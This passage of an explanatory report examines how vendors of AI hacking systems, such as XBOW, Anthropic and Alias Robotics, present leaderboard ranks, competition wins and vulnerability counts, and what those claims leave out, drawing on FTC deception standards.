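# Vendor marketing and selective disclosure in claims of AI hacking success

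## What a claim of AI hacking success says and leaves out

AI systems can now search software for security flaws and use them to break in, work that until recently only skilled people did. Their developers advertise leaderboard rankings, competition wins and counts of flaws found. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, a blog post from a startup that sells automated security testing, reported first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a platform where outside hackers report flaws to companies. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws. The company judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to roughly 50 organizations under a program called Project Glasswing. Even if every sentence in such an announcement is true, a reader may learn little about how good the system is, because that depends on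 facts beyond the headline number.

### The vocabulary of the claims

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let strangers read passwords out of a server's memory. A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed. Trivial flaws get CVEs as well as grave ones, so readers can't judge harm from a claim like "our system earned 20 CVEs". They need severity ratings, which indicate how serious each flaw is. A flaw that lets a stranger run commands on a bank's server would usually rate critical, while a page that reveals which software version the server runs would rate low.

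A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for vulnerability reports. A bank, for example, might pay $5,000 for a way into customer accounts. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) takes the same kind of report but usually pays nothing. A city government might list an address for security reports and thank people who send them. Someone then has to triage the reports, which means checking and ranking them. If three people report the same login flaw, the triage staff keep the first report, mark the others as duplicates, and rank the flaw above a cosmetic complaint.

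An AI system initially reports candidates, which are possible vulnerabilities that nobody has checked. A candidate becomes a confirmed finding when a named party, such as the owner of the bounty program, judges it real. A candidate that turns out not to be a vulnerability is a false positive. For example, a tool might flag a line that copies text without checking its length, even though an earlier line already checks the length.

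Precision is the share of a tool's reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of existing vulnerabilities that it finds. Suppose a program contains 20 vulnerabilities, and a tool sends 50 reports, of which 10 are real. Its precision is 10/50, or 20%, and its recall is 10/20, or 50%. A second tool sends 10 reports, of which 8 are real, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. The first tool looks better in an advertisement that counts only real vulnerabilities, 10 to 8, but people who had to read its 40 false reports might prefer the second. Recall is hard to measure outside a laboratory because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a live system contains.

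### True statements that mislead

Selective disclosure means publishing true results while leaving out facts that would change how a reader judges them. Suppose a vendor truthfully reports that its system broke into 40 web applications. The success rate is about 89% if the system tried 45 applications, but 1% if it tried 4,000. The claim is true either way, so a fact-checker would find no error in it. A false count is easier to deal with because someone with the logs could show that it was wrong.

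Vague praise, which advertising lawyers call puffery, asserts nothing that anyone could check. XBOW came close to puffery when it wrote that its product "operates much like a human pentester" (a penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their own systems). But the same passage says that the product needs no human input, which is a factual claim that a reader may hold the company to.

A claim may also omit details because of an embargo, the period in which the finder of a flaw withholds the details so that others can fix it first. One way to tell an embargo from selective disclosure is to ask whether the missing fact would help an attacker. An embargo can explain why a company has not published its exploit or the location of an unpatched flaw, since an attacker could use either. It seldom explains why a company has not published its failure rate, because the number of failed runs would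 rarely help an attacker.

The definition does not depend on motive, because a research team that never counted its failures can mislead readers as much as a marketing department that hid them. A definition that covered every omission would be useless, since every text leaves something out. American advertising law has had to distinguish misleading omissions from acceptable ones for decades.

### The Federal Trade Commission's test

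The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. Under its Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. An omission misleads when the seller leaves out qualifying information needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from being misleading, so a claim can be literally true and still deceive. The FTC adds, "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers."

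The Commission judges an advertisement by its effect on the audience it targets, so it gives more latitude to a pitch aimed at security chiefs, who know to ask about false positives, than to the same pitch aimed at the public. Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline. The Commission is less inclined to bring a case over goods that are cheap, often bought and easy to judge, because a seller who cheats loses repeat customers. Automated hacking tools are close to the opposite, since buyers cannot see the vulnerabilities that a tool missed.

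The FTC (1984) also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have at least the level of proof those words imply. Evidence obtained later may persuade the Commission not to sue, but it does not excuse the firm. A vendor's claim about an AI system may therefore have lacked a reasonable basis when it was published, even if it proves true six months later.

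The FTC applied both rules to an AI security product in its case against Evolv Technologies. Evolv sells scanners that look for weapons on people walking through, and more than 800 schools had them. According to the FTC, the company advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, one of them reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials turned up the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Like a tool that finds software flaws, a scanner that finds metal objects usually raises more false alarms when it is set to catch more.

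The second count of the complaint is closer to selective disclosure. Evolv had promoted a report by a sports-security research center as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the allegations in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page report to the public in which its scanner did fairly well, and withheld a 52-page version in which the scanner missed two very small handguns on two passes and caught only 58% of knives.

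Evolv settled in 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the court order that accompanies the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), so no court has found them true. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv said the FTC had challenged old marketing language and not the product's core efficacy. That is a generous reading, because the complaint alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. The order bars Evolv from making claims about its products' performance or any test results without sound evidence that holds up "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so the company cannot rely on the 25 pages and ignore the 52.

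The FTC still brings such cases, though within narrower bounds. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency has pulled back from policing AI products' capabilities but still pursues false claims about them. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), concludes from a recent case over advertising services that the FTC will also act when the customers are businesses, as most buyers of hacking tools are. The decisions of the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, are not legally binding, but a separate Holland & Knight (2026) bulletin notes that it has objected to demonstrations that imply a performance the AI cannot consistently deliver.

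### What a complete claim would state

The legal test asks whether an omission deceives a buyer. A reader who simply wants to know how capable a system is needs more than that. A complete claim would give:

- The targets tried, and who picked them. Forty break-ins among 50 banks are a different feat from 40 among 4,000 abandoned hobby sites.
- The number of attempts on each target. A system that succeeds in 1% of its runs has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and an announcement may mention only the success.
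- The failures, which include both the targets that held and the false positives that somebody had to throw away.
- Who confirmed the results. It may have been a validator (an automated check that a reported vulnerability really works), the company's own staff, a bounty program's owner, or a maintainer, the person responsible for an open-source project.
- The human role: who chose the targets, who built the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its attempts), and who reviewed the reports before they went out.
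- The cost, in computing and in staff time.
- A baseline, meaning the result of another model, tool or person on the same task.
- How the company chose the examples it shows. They may be all of its results, a random sample or the best three.

A vendor can omit items on this list without trying to conceal anything. Customers may forbid it to name targets, and a small team may never have recorded its costs. Omitting the attempts and failures is the most suspicious, because the system's logs normally contain them and publishing the totals reveals little sensitive information.

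Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called the examples in Anthropic's April announcement a "highlight reel" and pointed out that Anthropic had given no false alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output. They had reason to worry about false alarms, because researchers who tested similar models had found that an AI that detects nearly every real bug also reports plausible vulnerabilities in already patched code. Schneier and Lie did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and they saw its decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness. They asked for independent audits and mandatory publication of aggregate performance figures, which would supply several of the missing items on the list.

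### Who gains from the claims, and from debunking them

A security startup benefits directly from reporting a hacking success. XBOW ended its account of the leaderboard with an address for companies that want a demonstration. The same result also helps a startup raise money from investors.

The large AI developers have more complicated interests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described two companies preparing to sell shares to the public. Each had to persuade Wall Street that its business was growing fast, and governments that its models were not unacceptably dangerous. That same week, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area. Investors may read such a warning to regulators as an advertisement. The warning may still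 be true, since a company with a truly dangerous model would have to say much the same thing.

Critics have interests too. Schneier and Lie reported that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. That is useful evidence, but Aisle, as a rival, benefits if customers decide that Mythos is nothing special. Readers need the same kinds of facts to judge its replication as to judge the original claim, including how many false alarms the small models raised and how much a person had already narrowed the search for them.

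### A hard case: the cryptography statement of December 2026

Companies sometimes have a good reason to withhold most details of a finding. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps web traffic and payments secure. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they said they were withholding their methods and the exact timeline of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms chosen by the US standards institute NIST to withstand quantum computers.

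The statement omits nearly everything on the list above. It does not report attempts, failures, costs or a baseline, so readers cannot tell whether the result is a modest speed-up or a practical break. The human role is also unclear. In the key sentence, researchers find the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", but the models may have done nearly all of the work or only part of it.

This is technically selective disclosure, since the size of the weakness would change anyone's judgment. But the companies said they were leaving out the algorithm and the method, so readers have no false belief for the missing facts to correct, and a false belief is what the FTC looks for. Those two facts are also exactly what an attacker would want. "Embargo" is a better word, although most embargoes end with a patch and a weakness in the mathematics can't be patched. The algorithms have to be replaced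 everywhere, and Britain's timetable for its highest-priority systems runs to the end of 2030. The need for secrecy doesn't obviously extend to the models' share of the work or the number of failed attempts, although a company could argue that a cost or a date would help a hostile state judge how hard to try. The statement is decent evidence that the weaknesses exist but poor evidence of how good the models are at finding them.

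A British official has confirmed some of what the companies claimed. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. His confirmation therefore covers the weakness but not AI's part in finding it. For AI's part, the public has only the word of the companies and the US government. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies credited the discoveries to AI companies in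 a statement on December 2. The British confirmation is also not fully independent of the US government, because the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse's reported remarks leave open whether British analysts had worked through the mathematics themselves.

The companies' actions are also evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were planning to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which is expensive if the weaknesses are trivial. Anthropic had also disclosed more when less was at stake. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named its targets, a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES, and said that the attacks affected no system in use. If Anthropic used secrecy mainly to seem impressive, it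 would have had reason to be vaguer in July.

How much an outsider can check depends on the kind of attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), wrote that a full attack such as the one on HAWK is very easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The company could also demonstrate such an attack without revealing the method. Outsiders could generate fresh keys, hand over the public halves and see whether the company returns the private ones. No such demonstration is available for a subtler speed-up like the AES result. Green wrote that a computer-checked proof helps there, but experts still have to check that the theorem as written matches the claim.

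The remaining option is review by experts who see the work in confidence, and Anthropic's other results that autumn show what it can add. On November 16 the company gave several cryptographers its findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Rumors spread for two weeks, including false claims that the common encryption method RSA had been broken (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), and Otto (2026) reported its launch on November 29 in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. Anthropic published its papers a day later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, the main new attack needs a large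 quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best attacks already known. The attack matters because of how it scales and because someone may improve it.

Whitehouse vouched for the December discovery without giving any such measure. A panel like CIRG could disclose how close the attack is to being practical, how much of it the models devised, and how many tries they needed, all without naming the algorithm. A hash commitment, which is a digital fingerprint of the withheld papers, could later show that nobody had altered them, but not that they were correct.

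Confidential review may make reviewers hesitate to contradict the companies or the government. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote on December 4 that the people who knew the details were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. Everyone else had to piece together what had happened, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. On December 3, the day of Whitehouse's briefing, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both accounts can be right, because a valid weakness may fall far short of a break, but someone who read only one would have misunderstood what had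 happened.

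## Leaderboard ranks: what XBOW's first place measured

Outsiders cannot yet check the December cryptography findings. XBOW's leaderboard rank seems much easier to trust, because HackerOne keeps the score and the companies that receive the reports decide which flaws are real. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins also vouched for the rank, saying that no company's AI product had led the US board by reputation before, according to *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, went further in *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights* (2025), writing that the system had come first by "outperforming every human participant". The same post announced $75 million of new investment. XBOW did collect more points than anyone else on that board, but how well this supports de Moor's claim depends on how HackerOne awards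 points.

### How hackers earn points

The board ranks hackers by reputation, a running total that starts at 100. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, which may differ from those of mid-2025, a hacker gains 7 points when a program marks a report as triaged. HackerOne uses "triaged" more narrowly than usual, to mean that someone has already judged the report valid. The hacker keeps the 7 points if the program resolves the report and loses them if the program closes it some other way. A duplicate can earn 2 points. An "informative" report, which a program notes but does not act on, earns none. The hacker loses 5 points for a report that the program rejects as "not applicable" and 10 for spam.

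A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the program's usual payment. Suppose one program pays $200 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and another pays $10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000. A $300 bounty from the first program earns the full 50 points because it is one standard deviation above the mean. A $5,000 bounty from the second earns only 10. A hacker can therefore lead in reputation while earning much less money than lower-ranked hackers.

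The rules also favor volume. A report with a top bounty is worth 57 points, so 49 such reports total about 2,800. A hacker could reach the same total with 400 valid reports that earned no bounty. HackerOne publishes a points table for bounty programs and challenges but doesn't specify the values for VDPs. However, HackerOne's *Leaderboards* includes a reputation ranking for VDPs, so reports to at least some unpaid programs count (those to its "Essential" VDPs do not).

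Reports closed as "informative" don't lower a hacker's reputation, so a hacker can waste a lot of a program's time without losing rank. HackerOne tracks accuracy and severity separately, as "signal" and "impact". The ranking in HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* multiplies reputation by the hacker's percentile on each. A hacker with 3,000 points at the 90th percentile for signal and the 40th for impact would score 1,080, while one with 1,500 points at the 90th percentile for both would score 1,215. XBOW claimed first place for reputation alone.

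XBOW's impact seems to have been modest. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* gives it a "reputation score of around 17" and attributes the score to a focus on low- and medium-severity issues. Even a new account has 100 reputation points, so the figure is almost certainly XBOW's impact score, which CyberScoop says runs from 1 to 50. Prins told CyberScoop that AI tools in general "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact.

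### US, global and quarterly boards

HackerOne ranks the same points in many ways, including by country and by quarter, year or all time. In June 2025, XBOW was first on the US board for the second quarter. Country boards cover only hackers who have chosen a country in their profile settings, so XBOW ranked first among people and companies listed under the United States. A quarterly board shows who gained the most points in about three months, so someone with a decade of excellent reports may not appear near the top.

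The quarterly format also put XBOW at a disadvantage. Programs can take months to judge a report, so established hackers often collect points in the spring for work they did in the winter. XBOW noted that it had no backlog of older reports.

The company reported a bigger result in August 2025, when Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had "reached #1 globally in Q2". This answers the objection that the US leaderboard covered too small a field. The US and global claims are both specific enough to check, unlike the shorter versions in the press. Help Net Security's *XBOW’s AI reached the top ranks on HackerOne* had already called the rank global in its report on the June funding, when XBOW had claimed only the US rank. In a 2026 story on another funding round, SecurityWeek quoted de Moor as saying that XBOW "reached the top of the HackerOne leaderboard", without giving a country,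 quarter or scoring method.

### What happened to the 1,060 reports

XBOW published a breakdown of its reports with the June announcement. It said it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports and that its security team had reviewed each one first. The last column of the table applies HackerOne's current rules for bounty programs.

| Outcome by June 2025 | Reports | Reputation points per report |
|---|---|---|
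| Resolved | 130 | +7, plus any bounty points |
| Triaged | 303 | +7, plus any bounty points |
| New | 33 | None yet |
| Pending review | 125 | None yet |
| Duplicate | 208 | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original |
| Informative | 209 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | −5, or 0 if the hacker withdrew the report |

The listed outcomes sum to 1,044, about 16 short of the total. The gap is too small to matter, and XBOW may have rounded or taken the counts on different days.

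How accurate was the system? The tally supports at least three answers:

- 41%, if the 433 resolved and triaged reports count as successes and everything submitted goes in the denominator (433 of about 1,060).
- 49%, after removing the 158 new and pending reports, which no program had yet judged (433 of 886).
- 72%, if duplicates also count as real flaws (641 of 886).

The 49% is the better measure of how much useful new information XBOW sent program owners. The 72% is closer to precision, since a flaw that someone else reported first is still real, but it may be too high because a duplicate can repeat an invalid report. HackerOne's *Report States* also lets a program mark a report as a duplicate when one fix would resolve several submissions, so some of the 208 duplicates may be cases where XBOW reported the same underlying flaw more than once.

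The 72% may also be too low. XBOW said that many of its informative reports described flaws that the program's policy excluded, such as flaws in another company's software. If all 209 informative reports were real, the figure would be 96%. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's false positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. That range fits the tally only if most of the informative reports were real, and XBOW did not say how many were.

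The same post contradicts these figures by saying that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" and triaged as a real, actionable issue. By XBOW's own count, programs had not yet judged 158 submissions and had closed 245 more as informative or not applicable. XBOW may have meant that every report had passed its own checks, but program owners don't do those. The post also mentions "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities, which must include findings that XBOW never submitted to HackerOne, if the figure of 1,060 is right. XBOW printed the numbers that refute its confirmation claim a few paragraphs later, so the fault differs from selective disclosure, though a reader who stopped early would still have come away with a false belief.

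XBOW reported that over the previous 90 days program owners had classified its submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third of these 885 ratings were high or critical. But programs had accepted only 433 reports in XBOW's whole time on the platform, so at least 452 of the rated reports were duplicates, undecided or rejected. The post doesn't show how many of the 54 critical ones were among them. The 885 were also more than four-fifths of everything XBOW had submitted, so its climb up the leaderboard took place largely within those 90 days.

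XBOW also wrote that around 45% of its findings were awaiting resolution, and offered this as a sign of their volume and impact. The triaged, new and pending reports do make up 44% of the total. But two-thirds of those were triaged, and XBOW had explained earlier that most of the triaged reports came from VDPs that acknowledged the issue but took no further action. Those reports are weak evidence of impact because nobody intends to act on them.

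XBOW's 1,060 reports may also include the same flaw more than once. Its best-known find was a flaw in a Palo Alto Networks VPN product that affected more than 2,000 machines. If several HackerOne programs used that product, XBOW could have reported the flaw to each of them. It didn't say how many of its reports repeated a flaw it had already reported to another program.

### What the critics got right

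The most detailed criticism appeared online in early 2026, written by a former security researcher who disclosed that they were building a company in the same field. Three of the criticism's factual points are relevant to the rank, and some are better supported than others.

The best-supported criticism is that many of XBOW's reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs), which pay nothing, because XBOW said so in its own post. If most of the 303 triaged reports went to VDPs, then at least 152 of the 433 accepted reports, or 35%, did. The critic wrote that most of the programs were unpaid. That may be true, but the tally doesn't show it, since XBOW did not split its other outcomes by type of program. Skilled hackers who live on bounties have little reason to search unpaid programs, so XBOW probably faced weaker competition there.

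The critic also wrote that XBOW had earned less than $40,000 since opening its account in February 2024, citing its public HackerOne profile, which may not show every payment. De Moor's remarks to CyberScoop also suggest low earnings. He said that bounties had so far brought in less than the system cost to run. If the $40,000 figure is right, XBOW had earned at most about $92 for each of its 433 accepted reports, which is too little for a professional bounty hunter. But earnings are a poor measure of skill, because a VDP pays nothing even for a critical flaw.

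The claim that about 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting has the weakest sourcing. Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser, for instance because the website prints a search term back onto the page without cleaning it. Such flaws are common and fairly easy to test for automatically. A colleague of the critic posted the 90% figure on X after filtering the leaderboard by category. HackerOne offers that filter, so the method would work, but the figure is second-hand.

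The 90% figure is also hard to reconcile with the severity ratings. If 90% of the 885 rated reports were cross-site scripting (XSS), more than 200 of the 296 high and critical ones must have been XSS too. That is possible, because a script that hijacks an administrator's account can rate high, but the batch would be unusually severe. In a Hacker News thread opened by summarity, *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, a member of XBOW's team who posts as moyix conceded that there were "definitely a lot of XSS" but wrote that many other findings were critical.

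Other critics were less careful. One commenter wrote that the leaderboard measured upvotes, which is wrong. HackerOne has a separate board for upvotes.

Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US federal government, told CyberScoop that the badges on XBOW's profile were for more basic, "surface" finds. De Moor disagreed and promised more complex examples. But he had described a limitation to Bloomberg that supports Koran's view. He said XBOW had to be told that prescriptions on a medical website are private. It would not work out that a pharmacist may see many patients' prescriptions while one patient may not see another's. A system with that weakness can still earn many reputation points by finding flaws that look the same on every website.

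XBOW's defenders have a good reply to some of this criticism. Hackers had been automating parts of their work for years, according to Prins, and anyone could have run a scanner on the unpaid programs. If any tool could have earned those points, somebody would probably have earned them already. The flaws were also worth finding. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the internet is full of predictable errors of this kind, and he did not play down the value of a system that looks for them around the clock. The critics could make much of their case only because XBOW had published its tally, which few vendors in its position would have done.

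### How HackerOne changed the rankings, and who leads now

HackerOne reacted within months. Prins's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* described the board as no longer a contest of individual minds and announced plans to split it. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* then introduced separate rankings for individuals and for "collectives", a category that includes companies such as XBOW. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it. He did not base the distinction on AI use, since plenty of individual hackers use it too. Even before the split, the board compared a funded company using AI with individuals, nearly all of whom used some AI themselves, rather than a machine with unaided humans.

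The split makes the August 2025 claim harder to interpret, because Waisman did not say whether XBOW had come first among everyone or only among collectives. He said the company was "no longer focused on climbing the leaderboard" and would concentrate on customers. The critic of early 2026 observed that mostly the same freelancers led the boards as before, and took this as evidence against the hype. XBOW's change of plan reasonably explains its own absence from the top, but not why no other AI company had taken its place, even though models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

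By the summer of 2026, several sellers of automated penetration testing had at least appeared on the business leaderboard. One of them, FireCompass (2026), reported that it ranked third in the US for the second quarter. It also reported ranking second, ahead of XBOW, for reputation from high and critical flaws early in the third quarter. These ranks came from a July 17 view of the leaderboard limited to American businesses and web applications. In the same post, FireCompass wrote that its agents had "reached the world's top three".

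FireCompass also published its outcomes. Of 150 reports in the second quarter, programs had accepted 19 and marked 58 as duplicates, and 18 were still awaiting a decision.

| Share of reports | XBOW, to June 2025 | FireCompass, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of all submitted | 41% | 13% |
| Accepted, of those decided | 49% | 14% |
| Accepted or duplicate, of those decided | 72% | 58% |

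Nineteen accepted reports, plus any that programs accepted in the following weeks, were enough for third place, which suggests that there is little competition on the narrower leaderboards. FireCompass said it had many duplicates because it paid for only one shift of human reviewers a day, so rivals filed the same flaws while its own reports waited for review. That may be true, but a system that finds the same flaws as its rivals would also produce many duplicates.

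The vendor Shinobi (2026) was the next company to claim first place, with a screenshot of the business leaderboard dated August 10, 2026. It said programs had accepted more than 80% of its reports and the rest were duplicates. It checked each report by hand and mostly submitted those it rated high or critical, but it did not say how many it had submitted. HackerOne recalculates the leaderboards daily and resets them each quarter, so a lead in August is weak evidence of a company's rank in December. The business leaderboard also doesn't show how the company would rank against individuals.

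The types of flaw vendors report have changed more than their marketing has. In Shinobi's breakdown of 161 findings, only 6 were cross-site scripting. The largest group, with 62, was flaws that let one user reach another's data by changing an identifier in a request, as when a patient can read someone else's prescriptions. Broken access control, the broader category that includes these flaws, was also the largest in FireCompass's list. Both breakdowns come from the vendors.

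HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, is more cautious about AI's progress. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), an interview published in November, Sprague said AI remained less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Sprague would not predict how long people would keep that advantage. HackerOne sells access to a crowd of human hackers, so it has reason to stress what they do better. But Sprague also expected routine findings to pay less as automated tools make them easier to find, and routine findings lifted XBOW to first place.

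## Competition wins and benchmarks run by the vendor

Hackers on HackerOne choose their own targets, which is one reason XBOW's rank was hard to interpret. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), every team gets the same challenges and deadline. Each challenge hides a "flag", a secret string of text that a team can get only by breaking something, such as a badly encrypted message or a program that asks for a password. A team solves the challenge by getting the flag, so nobody needs to argue about whether a flaw was real.

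A team's rank in a hacking competition depends on the rules and the other entrants. If 20 teams each solve all but one challenge, organizers usually rank them by speed, so the teams in first and twentieth place may have solved the same challenges. A company that enters five agents has five chances at a high rank. A person who helps a stuck agent may win it a flag, and the scoreboard won't show that help. Beating 400 teams also means less if half of them signed up but never played.

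### Two accounts of "AI vs Humans"

In March 2025 the training platform Hack The Box and Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, held a 48-hour contest called "AI vs Humans". It had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company, entered its agent CAI. The company's paper, *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), reported that the agent placed first among AI teams and in the top 20 worldwide, and won $750. Palisade published its own account in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025).

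Both papers report that CAI solved 19 of the 20 challenges and finished 20th. By Palisade's account, it only narrowly beat the other AI teams. Six AI teams entered seven agents, four of which solved 19 challenges, and CAI won the tie because it captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, finished one place behind CAI, and Palisade had only prompted it to solve CTF challenges. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, while another entrant with 19 flags had spent 17 hours. The result is good evidence that the models of early 2025 could solve these puzzles, but it does little to show that CAI's scaffold added much.

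CAI also had few commercial rivals. Palisade had invited nine startups that sell offensive AI, expecting them to want a line like "our agent outperforms X% of humans" for their marketing, but none accepted. Alias Robotics had volunteered without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov guessed that the nine startups did not need public validation or got their credibility elsewhere, for instance from bug bounty rankings.

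The human field was also smaller than it looked, because 245 of the 403 registered teams solved nothing. Petrov and Volkov reported that CAI placed in the top 5% of all teams and the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also reported that CAI ranked sixth during the first three hours, after which they switched it off. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a later paper on the system, still cited the sixth place. At Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box contest the following week, CAI ranked 22nd after three hours and 859th of 8,129 teams at the end. An early ranking favors a fast system, because people with days left have little reason to hurry. The final ranking may be unfair to CAI, since it had stopped while its rivals kept playing. The number of challenges solved depends less on speed, and CAI solved 20 of 62 at Cyber Apocalypse.

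The choice of challenges affected the results even more. For "AI vs Humans", Palisade picked puzzles that an agent could solve on its own computer and set the difficulty so that one of its existing agents would solve about half. In Cyber Apocalypse, about two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with an outside machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its software to do. Its Claude Code agent, which had finished one place behind CAI in "AI vs Humans", solved 5 of the 62 challenges and came 2,496th.

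Petrov and Volkov called the agents "fully autonomous", whereas the CAI team described a "mostly autonomous setup, with minimal human supervision". Neither paper reports how often humans intervened, which matters because four agents tied and a single hint could have changed their order.

Palisade was also arguing for a position, that open contests bring out abilities in-house tests miss, and it sometimes described AI's results generously. Petrov and Volkov rounded position 859 of 8,129, which is the top 10.6%, to the top 10%. They also wrote that AI agents could "reliably" solve challenges that take a median participant an hour or less, but they measured the length of task at which agents succeed half the time.

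### What CAI's speed multiples average

The CAI paper claims that the system was 11 times faster than humans overall and up to 3,600 times faster on specific tasks. These figures come from a separate comparison on 54 exercises, most of them from public training sites and past contests. Palisade's one-hour estimate used the median participant, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI with the fastest person on each exercise, which is a much harder standard when people are racing.

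CAI's 11-fold speedup over humans is the total human time divided by CAI's total time, so a few very long human times can dominate it. Three Hack The Box puzzles rated "very easy" supply 64% of the human total. On one of them, SpookyPass, the fastest human time is 4 days and 19 hours, against 19 seconds for CAI. The other two have human times of 199,320 and 199,260 seconds (about 55 hours), exactly a minute apart. On another very easy puzzle, the fastest person needed ten seconds. The clock was probably running on some of these puzzles before anybody had started, since the best human is unlikely to have worked for almost five days on a beginner's puzzle.

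The human total for robotics is also odd, at exactly three and a half days, which looks like an estimate. Leaving out these entries changes the result a great deal:

| Exercises counted | Human time | CAI time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 355 hours | 31 hours | 11 |
| Without the three very easy puzzles | 128 hours | 31 hours | 4.1 |
| Without those puzzles or robotics | 44 hours | 31 hours | 1.4 |

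The paper's claim that CAI was 156 times cheaper has the same weakness, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues priced human hours at €45 each but counted only model fees for CAI, not the time of the people supervising it. For most comparisons, they also chose the best-performing combination of model and agent design, which a customer facing a new target wouldn't know in advance.

The same paper reports a better test, on Hack The Box "machines", which are whole computers that a hacker has to break into in several stages. CAI beat the fastest human on one of 11 machines and took 27 hours in total, compared with 16 for the fastest humans. On 18 single puzzles, it was 346 times faster overall. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concluded that the machines were the more realistic benchmark, because people play them more competitively. They published everything a reader needs to correct the headline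 claim, but the abstract gives the 11-fold and 3,600-fold speedups and leaves out the machine results.

### XBOW's 104 challenges

A vendor that builds its own benchmark controls both the questions and the reporting. In 2024 XBOW commissioned 104 web hacking challenges from penetration-testing firms. XBOW (2024) wrote that it gave the firms a list of vulnerability types and left the design to them. This prevented XBOW's engineers from picking challenges that suited their product. The challenges were also new, so no model could have memorized the answers.

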